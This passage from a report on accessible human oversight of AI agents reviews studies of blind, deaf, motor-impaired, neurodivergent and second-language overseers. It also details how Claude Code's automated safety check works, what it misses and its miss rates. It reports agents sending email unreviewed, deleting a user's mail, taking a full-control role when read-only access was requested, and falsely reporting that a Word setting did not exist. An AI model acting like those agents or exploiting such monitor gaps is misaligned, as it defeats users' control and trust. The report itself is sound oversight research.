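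Tang and colleagues found that sighted people also miss alternatives when they watch an agent use manipulative websites. A sighted person can at least look at the shop's page and see the other bottles, but a blind person has to go through the page item by item, which is the work they had hoped to avoid. The agent still helped these participants, who completed 40% of tasks with it and 25% with a screen reader alone, and took 42 seconds per task instead of 217.

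Peng and colleagues built Morae, an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make. It first takes any actions needed to find the options, such as sorting drinks by price. At each step, it also answers questions such as whether several items fit the request or whether an important detail is missing. It records whether any answer is yes and whether it has gathered enough information for the user to make an informed choice.

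| Result of the check | What Morae does |
|---|---|
| A = 0 | Continues with the task |
| A = 1 and I = 0 | Gathers more information |
| A = 1 and I = 1 | Pauses and asks the user |

For the sparkling water, Morae would find the equally cheap bottles (A = 1), record their flavours and ratings (I = 1), and then pause. It presents the options as a form with headings and buttons that a screen reader can navigate. It plays different sounds when it clicks, types, asks the user a question or completes an action.

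In a test on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause so the user could make a choice, Morae paused at about 70% of the moments when it should have. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or too early. It succeeded at 65.6% of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator. On the other tasks, where its extra questions got in the way, it succeeded at only 44.8%, compared with Operator's 55.5%.

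Ten other blind and low-vision people then used all three agents for shopping, calendar and document tasks.

| Average result | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Awareness of results (rated 1–7) | 2.6 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Time taken | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants took longer with Morae mainly because it gave them decisions to make. Operator worked in a remote browser and showed them pictures of the page. They couldn't examine those pictures with their own screen readers, so they had to trust Operator's account of what it had done.

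Peng and colleagues also measured how varied people's choices were, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of choosing option x. Entropy is 0 if everyone ends up with the same drink, and rises as the choices spread more evenly across the options. It was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with TaxyAI. Higher entropy alone is weak evidence of greater control, since an agent picking drinks at random would also produce varied choices. The number of choices that matched people's preferences is stronger evidence.

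All ten participants preferred Morae, but its developers ran the comparison and took the tasks from their own test set. Participants also rated their own awareness, and those scores may not reflect how many errors they would catch. In the Magentic-UI study, a new display made people more confident when they had missed an error.

Participants disagreed about how often an agent should pause. One was comfortable letting it proceed but thought other blind people might want more chances to check, and suggested a setting for this. A setting seems better than assuming all screen reader users want the same amount of control.

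### Half-finished work in daily use

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) followed eight blind people for three weeks as they used an agent in programs such as Word and Excel. The researchers built an interface that let participants use a screen reader to give commands, follow the agent's progress and review its actions. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, completed 52.5% of the 1,258 commands participants gave. Newer models may well do better, but the ways this agent failed are still instructive.

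The agent partly completed another 431 tasks, finishing 68.3% of the necessary steps on average. When one participant asked it to save a Word file as a PDF, it found the right option but never pressed the final Save button. In Excel, it created a new sheet, did not detect that the task was complete, and kept creating more. It also wrongly reported that Word had no setting for custom margins.

A sighted person might notice that an agent had added extra sheets to a spreadsheet when their tabs appeared at the bottom of the window. A blind person would need a message based on the state of the file, such as "four new sheets created; you asked for one". A list of the agent's clicks would be less useful, since each click might sound reasonable. A report that a setting doesn't exist is harder to check, because the user would have to search the same menus they had asked the agent to search.

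Participants wanted to confirm actions that were important or hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some avoided giving the agent tasks that involved banking, passwords or personal documents, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the agent would handle those tasks. Participants also wanted help that left the action to them, such as a description of the available options and the next step.

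Visual results are especially hard for blind and low-vision people to check, because doing so may require sight. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026), five blind and low-vision people used a coding agent to create camera tools, including one for identifying an Uber ride. If such a tool picks out the wrong car, its user may not find out until they speak to the driver. A second AI model can be used to check visual results, as in Morae, but it may make the same mistake.

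### What the web accessibility guidelines require

The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2 contain testable criteria for websites, several of which address problems that overseers encounter. Designers also apply many of the criteria to other software, though they suit text terminals less well. Some laws also require accessibility.

| Problem for the overseer | Criterion | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
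|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing announces that the agent has finished | Status messages | Assistive technology can announce the message without moving the focus | The next message may drown it out |
| A request expires before the person can answer | Timing adjustable | With some exceptions, the person can turn off, change or extend the time limit | The agent may keep acting while the person looks for Stop |
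| Only colour separates added and removed lines | Use of colour | Colour is not the only visual way of showing the difference | The changes may still be hard to follow by ear |
| The text of a request blends into the background | Contrast | A ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text and 3 to 1 for large text | The request may be readable but unclear |
| A Stop button is too small to hit reliably | Target size | At least 24 by 24 CSS pixels (the web's standard unit), or enough space around the button, with some exceptions | A keyboard user may need many keystrokes to reach it |
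| The agent makes a purchase or deletes data by mistake | Error prevention | The person can reverse the action, correct errors the system has checked for, or review and confirm it first | The person may confirm without understanding |

The contrast criterion shows why tools that fix their own colours cause so many complaints. It uses the luminance, or relative brightness, of the text and the background, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

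contrast ratio = (lighter luminance + 0.05) ÷ (darker luminance + 0.05)

Grey text with a luminance of 0.20 has a contrast ratio of 0.25 ÷ 0.05 = 5 on a black background, which is high enough for ordinary text. On a white background, the ratio is 1.05 ÷ 0.25 = 4.2, which is too low. If a developer tests the grey only on a dark terminal, people who need a light one may be unable to read it.

The criterion on timing matters for Yan's proposal to show a short countdown before the agent takes a reversible action, because a person who uses a screen reader or a switch might need to extend the countdown or turn it off. But the criterion covers only time limits that the software sets. It doesn't cover an agent that deletes emails while its overseer searches for Stop, even though a longer search means more deleted emails.

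A long trace can meet every criterion in the table and still be impractical to review by ear. At 300 words a minute, 3,000 words take ten minutes to hear. Headings let a listener jump between sections, but they don't show which section contains the mistake. A short list of assumptions, like the Specification display in the Magentic-UI studies, might suit screen-reader users better than a flowchart, as long as each item leads to its evidence. Researchers would still need to test this with screen-reader users.

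Diagrams could be especially unhelpful to screen-reader users. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) cites a study by Sharif and colleagues in which they spent 211% more time on online data visualisations than other people did and were 61% less accurate. A dashboard that slowed an overseer that much would sharply reduce the number of agents they could supervise.

Patapati proposes a benchmark of 225 web tasks to test how well agents explain themselves. An agent has to describe each step in a form suited to nonvisual use, and must not claim that something has changed before the change is visible. In 43 tasks, it must also stop for approval before an important final action, such as a payment. The best of three Gemini Flash models passed 44% of the 25 tasks used in the experiment. No blind people took part, so the results don't show whether the explanations would help someone catch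 an error.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) do not require a shopping agent to mention the options it didn't pick, such as other flavours of sparkling water. The agent could label every button and announce every step and still hide those choices from the user. Designers therefore need to ask people what they understood about the agent's work, as well as check the interface against the WCAG criteria.

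### Deaf, motor-impaired and neurodivergent overseers

There seems to be no published test of how well deaf people, people with limited movement or neurodivergent people (such as those with autism, dyslexia or ADHD) catch an AI agent's errors. Studies of other technology suggest what might go wrong, but they can't show how often it does.

Deaf people can read a written trace, so their main difficulties may involve sounds and speech. Many of them couldn't use the tones that helped blind participants use Morae, which is a reason to provide visible and vibrating alerts too. A spoken "stop" could also be unreliable. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) recruited 20 people, seven of whom spoke to a voice assistant at home. Only one of the seven said it always understood them. The group was very small and used a different kind of system, but a stop control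 shouldn't depend on speech recognition that fails for some users.

People with severe motor disabilities may use eye tracking or a sip-and-puff device, operated by breathing into or sucking on a tube. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, a 2025 review, describes such controls as slow, error-prone and tiring. These drawbacks make delegation attractive, because one instruction to an agent can replace hundreds of selections, but they also make it harder to stop the agent quickly. If an agent takes two actions a second and a user needs 15 seconds to select Stop, the agent will take 30 more actions before it stops.

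A dedicated switch that works from anywhere on the screen would let overseers stop the agent sooner. Imprecise input devices also make accidental selections more likely, and a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken approval, so it makes sense to require one action for stopping and two for approving something irreversible, even though the second step is tiring.

Research on assistive robots has tackled similar problems by letting the person indicate a goal while the robot manages the detailed movements. However, its results may not apply to the people who need such robots most. For example, *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed for people with severe motor disabilities, but one of its studies used participants without motor impairments. People who can rest their eyes and use a mouse for the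 rest of the day won't experience the same fatigue as those who depend on eye tracking.

Neurodivergent people may have difficulty with the reading and task-switching that oversight requires. *An Empirical Investigation of the Experiences of Dyslexic Software Engineers* (2025) drew on ten interviews, three blog posts and 153 Reddit posts. The engineers reported difficulties with reading and writing, and some used text-to-speech or generative AI to help. An overseer who relies on text-to-speech would lose that help if the software couldn't read an approval prompt.

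*Investigating the Experience of Autistic Individuals in Software Engineering* (2025) cites earlier research in which neurodivergent people, especially those with ADHD, had more trouble planning and staying focused when they had to switch tasks. Supervising several agents involves constant switching, so it could be particularly hard for them, though an agent that kept a clear list of unfinished work might make switching easier. Research on how AI affects developers with ADHD has begun. One example, *Two's a Crowd* (2026), is about having a person or an AI system present during work, not about supervising an agent.

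People with other cognitive disabilities are also missing from the main studies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge including no cognitively impaired participants, and Peng and colleagues leave simpler text for people with cognitive disabilities to future work. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) argue that plain language and accessibility are necessary for a wide range of people to review AI output. Their system rewrites medication instructions for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities, and sends the rewritten text to human reviewers if automatic checks find it hard to read or inconsistent with the prescription. They have not yet tested the system with users.

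The caution about automatic rewriting also applies to approval prompts. "Switch to a cheaper room?" is easier to read than the full booking terms, but a person who sees only that question won't know they are about to give up a refundable room.

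## Expertise, language and problem-solving style

The information an interface has to show depends on what the overseer already knows. If a prompt doesn't say whether the cheaper of two hotel rooms is refundable, someone who has booked many rooms might ask, but someone who has booked few might not think to.

Knowledge of the task helps a person recognise a wrong result. Knowledge of the AI system helps them guess how it might go wrong, for example by making up a price it couldn't find. Knowledge of the interface helps them find the evidence and use the right control. A person can be an expert in one of these and a beginner in the others.

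### A caseworker, an engineer and one screen

Suppose an agent prepares decisions on housing benefit, and a claimant qualifies with an income of up to €1,250 a month. The agent finds a payslip for €1,200, takes it as a month's pay and recommends approval. But this claimant's employer pays every four weeks, or 13 times a year, so the monthly income is too high:

€1,200 × 13 ÷ 12 = €1,300

A caseworker who sees the dates on the payslip could catch this quickly, but an engineer who has never dealt with four-weekly pay might find nothing wrong, because the software worked as intended.

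In another claim, the agent can't open the latest payslip because a server is too slow to respond, so it uses one from the previous year. The log records a "504" error followed by a request for an older file. An engineer would probably understand this at once, but a caseworker might not know that the error affects the claim.

A screen full of error codes would suit the engineer, but the caseworker would struggle to find the payslip dates they need. A summary such as "Income: €1,200 a month" would be easier for the caseworker to read but would hide the uncertain pay period and the unreadable newer payslip. It would be better to show the payslip's date, mark the pay period as unconfirmed, and add "newer payslip could not be opened" with a link to the log.

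Either person could still make a mistake if the interface is new to them. If "Hold" delays only the letter to the claimant and "Return" stops the payment, a caseworker who has found the error may press the wrong button.

Explanations do not fully make up for missing knowledge of the task. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which some explanations helped people understand an AI model better, but only in tasks they felt they knew well. Warnings may not make up for missing knowledge either. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites a study by Virk and Liu in which people who didn't program often missed critical flaws in AI-written data analyses, even after a warning that the AI makes mistakes. This fits the earlier finding that less skilled programmers fixed fewer silent defects.

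### Oversight in public offices

In a public office, the caseworker and the engineer may work in different departments and rarely speak. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and a municipal one. In these agencies, separate units or individuals handle data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and can veto a project. Project teams consult them when something changes, such as when a project starts using a new kind of data. Oversight generally does not continue after approval.

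Schmitz and colleagues argue that this arrangement will not work for agents, because they act too often for staff to consult another unit each time. The departments that use the agents would then have to do much of the daily oversight. But the officials reported that employees outside the digital units tend to have few digital skills and a heavy workload, and that they see supervising imperfect software as a further burden.

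The researchers therefore recommend designing monitoring tools so that technical teams and subject experts can each do their own part. Current tools often mix the two roles. They also recommend that non-technical staff help design their own controls, and that these controls use the language of their work. In the benefits example, a caseworker could choose "ask for a newer payslip" or "send to a senior colleague", while the engineer could restart a failed request.

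These recommendations are sensible, but they are the researchers' inferences, and nobody in the study tested an interface. The interviews were mainly about how agencies currently oversee digital projects, and the officials had all taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated.

Separate screens also create a risk that neither the caseworker nor the engineer deals with a problem, as might happen with the missing payslip. A "report a technical problem" button could let the caseworker send the relevant part of the log to the engineer. The interface should also show what it doesn't cover, since Schmitz and colleagues point out that many public services still depend on old systems and partly manual processes. If a colleague has approved an exception on paper, the agent's log won't contain it.

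### Computer science students who were new to agents

Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 computer science undergraduates to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. All of them had used ChatGPT, but few had much experience with software that acts on a person's behalf. The students rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
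|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected. One had told the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to review it. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for the feeling that an agent did something competently but should have asked first. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved the schedule as a file.

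Submitting the wrong file could have hurt a student's grade, yet few students wanted the agent to ask first. The researchers suggest that people care most about actions they can't reverse and that others will see. In the file task, the agent only gave advice, so the student could check it before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways. The email task also had the lowest success rating, which may explain part of the fall in trust.

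The students found OpenClaw easy to learn (4.60 out of 5) but were less sure that they understood why it acted as it did (3.75). People can apparently learn to use a chat window in a single session without learning what the agent behind it is likely to do. A preview before each outgoing message would help with this, and 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews. The students also thought OpenClaw could suit ordinary users (4.70), but computer science students are not well placed to judge that. The study measured their opinions, not how many errors they caught.

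### GenderMag and its five problem-solving styles

People with the same knowledge may approach an unfamiliar screen differently. Margaret Burnett, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, and colleagues developed GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) to find software features that work badly for some of these approaches. It considers five problem-solving styles, each of which spans a range. The last column of the table is an inference from the definitions of these styles, not a research finding.

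| Style | Range | Possible effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Motives | From using technology to get something done to enjoying it for its own sake | A person who only wants the booking may never open the trace |
| Computer self-efficacy | From low to high confidence in one's own ability with computers | A person with low confidence may blame themselves for the agent's mistake |
| Attitude to risk | From avoiding unfamiliar features to trying them readily | A cautious person may not dare to press "Take over task" |
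| Information processing | From gathering a lot of information before acting to acting on the first promising piece | A person who acts early may stop reading at the first green tick |
| Learning | From following a set process to tinkering | A tinkerer may try out a control while the agent is working on real files |

Designers who use the method imagine a user, such as "Abi", who is cautious, has low confidence with computers, wants to get a task done, gathers a lot of information and learns by following a process. "Tim" has the opposite styles, and "Pat" has a mixture. At each step of a task, the designers ask whether Abi would have this goal, take this action and know afterwards that it had worked. Asking the last question would reveal the problem with the Stop button in Chrome's side panel, which ends Gemini Spark's browsing but not necessarily its task.

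In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) observed three teams using GenderMag on their own AI products. The teams found 83 problems in the information the AI gave users, and their fixes covered 47. One product helps grape growers decide when to use expensive frost protection. It charts the forecast temperature against the temperature at which the AI expects half the crop to die. A grower who knows a great deal about vines may still be unable to tell from the chart what to do. The teams found these problems by imagining users, so the count doesn't show how many real growers would have trouble.

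### Who benefits from AI design guidelines

*Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues, 2024) examines who benefits when designers follow Microsoft's guidelines for AI products. It analyzes 16 experiments, each testing one guideline, with 1,016 participants in total. Participants read descriptions of two versions of an AI feature in office software, only one of which followed the guideline. For example, one version of a presentation coach told users that it would comment on their speed, filler words and inappropriate words, while the other promised only to help them improve their style. Participants then rated how they would feel about each version, including how much in control they would feel. They also completed a 36-question survey of their problem-solving styles.

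Products that followed a guideline were almost always more inclusive, meaning that people with particular problem-solving styles rated their experience higher, though the same people did not always gain the most. Products that gave users more control were also more inclusive.

*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the analysis, counts 112 cases in which people towards opposite ends of a problem-solving style gave significantly different ratings. In 95 of these, the people closer to Abi gave the lower ratings. In one experiment, a button offering an explanation made both cautious and risk-tolerant people feel more in control, but almost all of those who still did not feel in control were cautious. They had read about the button without seeing an explanation, so showing an example beside the button might help.

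Some gaps remained when the product followed the guideline. Cautious people were more suspicious of the product than others were, whether or not it showed information relevant to their current task. One of them worried that the version showing this information was using their browsing history.

The figure of 112 needs some caution. Each experiment allowed up to 100 comparisons (five styles, ten ratings and two products), and the count includes differences that disappear after a statistical correction for running so many tests. Chance is less likely to explain the direction of the differences, but the ratings overlap, so these are not 112 separate findings. A more basic limitation is that participants only read about the products, and a person who expects to feel in control may still miss an agent's errors.

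The styles are related to gender, but loosely. The table shows the percentage of people who had at least three of Abi's five styles.

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 39% | 32% |
| 25–34 | 49% | 33% |
| 35–44 | 50% | 33% |
| 45–54 | 59% | 36% |
| 55–64 | 64% | 55% |

Overall, 51% of women and 34% of men were in this group. A designer who knew only that a user was a woman could therefore guess whether she belonged to it with little better than chance accuracy. The difference between women and men was statistically significant only between the ages of 25 and 54, and the oldest group had only 58 people. The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it doesn't show that anyone's style changes as they get older. Supporting the whole range of styles makes more sense than offering a "women's" or "older person's" version of a screen.

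### When a redesign helps people understand but not predict

Hamid and colleagues tested a GenderMag redesign on people who watched AI agents, a task closer to oversight. The 69 participants, none of whom had ever taken an AI course, watched two agents play a game similar to noughts and crosses on a 36-square board. They predicted 17 of one agent's moves and looked for flaws in its reasoning after each one. The redesigned interface gave the agent's exact estimates of its chances and listed the five squares it had rated highest for its previous move.

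| Average result | Original (34 people) | Redesigned (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding score (higher is better) | 109 | 129 |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.113 | 0.126 |

Women and people with mostly Abi-like styles understood the agent better with the redesign. The gap between men's and women's median scores fell from 44 points to 24.

However, the redesign may have made people worse at predicting what the agent would do. Before one move, 20 of the 34 people with the original interface chose the right square, compared with 8 of the 35 with the redesign. The list of five squares did not include the right one, because the opponent had since changed the game. Overseers need to predict an agent's next step to decide whether to let it continue, so an interface should probably remove or mark such a list once the situation has changed.

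Neither overall difference is certain. The p-value for understanding was 0.049 on a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two designs were equally good.) A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give about 0.10, close to the 0.09 for prediction. The evidence that the redesign helped understanding is therefore about as strong as the evidence that it harmed prediction. Participants also earned credit for understanding each time they made a correct point, so those who wrote more could score higher.

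### Reading in a second language

An overseer can know the task and the agent well but read the interface's language slowly. Suppose a caseworker reads 240 words a minute in their first language and 120 in their second. A 1,200-word trace would take 5 minutes to read in the first language and 10 in the second. Over 20 claims with one such trace each, reading in the second language would add 100 minutes, and a caseworker with a daily quota would be tempted to skim.

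Anderson, Li and colleagues cite a study by Pal and colleagues in which native English speakers were more satisfied with voice assistants than non-native speakers. The study is direct evidence that the two groups' experiences differ, but it doesn't show that non-native speakers would catch fewer of an agent's errors. The discussion that follows is mostly inference.

Short prompts can be harder to understand than long ones if the meaning depends on one word. "Cancel the change?" with the buttons "OK" and "Cancel" could confuse even a fluent reader. Buttons that name the outcome, such as "Keep refundable room" and "Switch to nonrefundable room", should be easier to understand in any language, and easier to translate because each makes sense by itself.

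Translation could save a lot of time, but it can introduce mistakes. A German rental contract may give the *Kaltmiete*, the rent without heating. If the interface translates this as "rent", a caseworker might compare it with a limit that includes heating and approve the wrong amount. Showing the original word beside the translation would give the caseworker a chance to ask about it. File names and commands should stay untranslated, and a date such as 03/04 should have the month written out.

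A person can check the translation of buttons and standard warnings once, before anyone uses them. An agent's explanations are new each time, so they need automatic translation. If an agent makes an error because it misunderstood a document, and then translates its own explanation, it may repeat the misunderstanding, and the overseer will have no independent evidence of what the document meant.

How much plain wording improves decisions is also uncertain. The most successful prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues contained more information than the short description, so the results can't show how much the wording contributed. To find out, researchers could give people the same facts in plain and technical language, or in their first and second languages, and count unsafe approvals and unnecessary refusals.

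People who don't read well in any language may need the prompt read aloud, with a way to repeat the amount or the recipient. Symbols alone will rarely be enough, because although a red stop button needs no text, an icon can't convey that a tenant will lose €80 a month.

### When overseers bring their own preferences

An overseer may have the necessary knowledge, read the screen easily and still make an unfair decision. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock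 or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done or how much they had repaid.

Some participants chose without help. Others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

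People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, their choices had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not reduce the preference for Germans. With the generic AI, choices favoured men over women and Germans over Italians. Choices shifted even though people did not follow the recommendations closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

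The preferences participants had stated beforehand influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. Germans and Italians both tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. An overseer who overrides the AI can therefore correct its bias or add their own.

In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing this guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An interface could show a recruiter how often they had overridden recommendations for men and for women, although a few dozen decisions might be too few to reveal a pattern.

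The experiment differs from most oversight because participants chose between applicants instead of monitoring a system. Most participants would also have earned more by always following either AI, so someone who rejected the generic AI out of fairness might have given up money. Some employees face a similar conflict, but others have a duty to prevent discrimination and managers who support them.

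Discrimination can also be invisible in a single case. If an AI recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women, a recruiter who reviews one rejected woman at a time may find every rejection defensible. In a hiring example, Gaube and colleagues list separate checks for whether the AI assesses individual applicants adequately, works properly for whole groups, and discriminates. They give the example of an AI that evaluates interviews and may treat applicants unfairly if English is not their first language. To notice this, an overseer would need group results as well as a recording of one interview.

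### Would a more diverse group catch more?

Organisations may hope that a more diverse set of overseers will catch more errors. This depends on whether the overseers miss different things. Suppose the caseworker and the engineer each catch half of an agent's errors. If they catch the same half, the pair does no better than one person. If their misses are unrelated, the pair catches 75%:

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

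If half of the errors are misread rules, which the caseworker always catches, and half are technical failures, which the engineer always catches, the two together catch every error.

A second reviewer can also increase false alarms. If either reviewer can reject a decision, and each independently rejects 10% of sound decisions by mistake, together they will reject 19% of them. A benefits claimant could then wait longer for money they are owed.

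The argument seems strongest for differences in knowledge, because people who know different things can recognise different errors. Differences in background might also help. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that a German and an Italian recruiter would often disagree about nationality, and that disagreement could make them notice a bias. But the experiment tested people individually, so it can't show what a mixed pair would do. Two people from different countries may also share a preference, such as for younger applicants, and neither would question it.

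People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Anderson, Li and colleagues cite a study by van Berkel and colleagues in which men were more likely than women to see AI systems as fair, both for loans and for predicting reoffending. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an employer's overseer has to accept the AI provider's interpretation of fairness. Until somebody with authority settles such questions, a group that raises more objections has not necessarily caught more errors.

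Fair access to the role is a separate matter. A caseworker who reads the language slowly should be able to supervise an agent if a suitable interface lets them do it well, even if they catch the same errors as their colleagues. Access also affects any benefit from diversity, because a team member who can't follow the trace has little chance to contribute what they know about four-weekly pay.

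## Setting plans and limits while software checks single actions

A caseworker who knows about four-weekly pay can use that knowledge only if the agent waits for them to check its work. Approval prompts make the agent wait, but they become impractical as agents work faster and for longer. The best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues took people about 33 seconds to answer. At that rate, if an agent took 600 actions overnight, someone would spend about five and a half hours answering prompts.

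Agents also take on work that their overseers can't do. The developer who released a feature in Go could have approved every command without knowing whether the code was good. Foster argues that nobody can supervise hundreds of agents in detail, so people need criteria for when an agent must stop and ask.

People can instead make fewer, larger decisions. A person approves a plan, sets limits on what the agent may access, change or spend, and handles exceptions, while software checks each action. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests, which suggests that plans get more scrutiny. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that some developers already set controls before the agent starts, which prevents some problems.

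### How Claude Code's automated check works

Auto mode in Claude Code works this way. According to Anthropic, the agent can always read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review those changes later. The automated check reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python program, because they would let risky commands bypass the check.

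The checking model receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't sway the check. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. In Anthropic's tests, the check did worse when it received this material. But without it, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the model can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

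More than twenty default rules cover actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted sources, or bypass review and affect other people's work. The check also depends on what the user authorised, and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the check caught the mismatch when the agent chose a role with full control of the account.

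The check works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of those in which the agent had gone too far. Adding the slower stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to reduce interruptions.

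In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. It might treat a request to tidy up code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Better detection of dangerous commands would not solve this, because the mistake is about what the user meant.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without an interface where someone can respond, the process ends instead.

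At the 0.4% rate, about 5,000 ordinary actions would produce twenty needless blocks. If a session reaches the limit much sooner, the agent probably keeps exceeding its authority or the rules don't suit the work. Either way, the person returns to a difficult case, perhaps after hours away, much like Bainbridge's plant operators. A list of the blocked actions, with the rule that stopped each one, would help them more than another approval prompt.

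The check caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did, but it doesn't look for poor work. Code that mishandles refunds could get through because edits inside the project skip the check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Tiers in Operator and Bedrock

Other companies use different forms of oversight for different actions. OpenAI described three tiers for Operator. Amazon describes two for agents built with Bedrock, its service for developing AI applications. The last column of the table is an inference from these descriptions.

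| Product and tier | What the person does | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: confirmation | Approves an action with real-world consequences | Enough information to judge one request |
| Operator: watch mode | Actively supervises the agent on sensitive sites, such as email | Steady attention and a page they can follow |
| Operator: refusal | Nothing, because the agent declines the task | Another way to get the task done |
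| Bedrock: confirmation | Approves a proposed action | Enough information to judge one request |
| Bedrock: return of control | Changes the details or adds information before the action runs | Knowledge of what the details should be |

Operator's tiers depend on how risky the action is, whereas Bedrock's differ in how much the person can change. The two ideas would work well together. For example, a traveller who sees the wrong date in a confirmation request needs to be able to correct it, because refusing the booking only makes the agent try again.

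Watch mode is the most demanding tier because it relies on the sustained attention that Mackworth's watchers could not maintain. It could also exclude blind overseers if their screen readers can't read Operator's pictures of the page.

Assigning actions to tiers is difficult too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive. A rule that allows clicks and restricts shell commands would let that click through, so the software has to check what the action will do.

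Timing matters as much as the choice of tier. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message comes too late for consent. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which controls an outsider could identify. They could tell how the software manages the agent's use of tools in 40, but could tell where the checkpoints were in only 6. The sample was not representative, and products may have controls that their makers haven't described. Still, somebody choosing an agent may struggle to find out when it will stop and ask.

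*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that software track which planned actions depend on one another, so that holding one for approval suspends only those that need its result. While a traveller considers a flight, for example, the agent could go on comparing museums, but it should not book a hotel for dates that depend on the flight. Pauses would then delay less work, and people would have less reason to switch the approval prompts off.

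### Plans prevented more problems than people corrected

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the overall arrangement of oversight matters. The study had 48 people oversee agents on live websites and compared four strategies, defined by how the work was delegated and how closely the person stayed engaged.

The oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than how well they corrected them. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at intervening when one occurred.

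A simple calculation shows why this is still useful:

uncorrected actions = problematic actions × (1 − share corrected)

Suppose an agent takes 10 problematic actions and the overseer corrects 40% of them, leaving 6. If a better plan reduces the problematic actions to 5, the same correction rate leaves 3. Without the better plan, the overseer would have to correct 70% to leave 3. These numbers are invented, but the experiments on displays and reviews suggest that such a large gain in detection would be hard to achieve.

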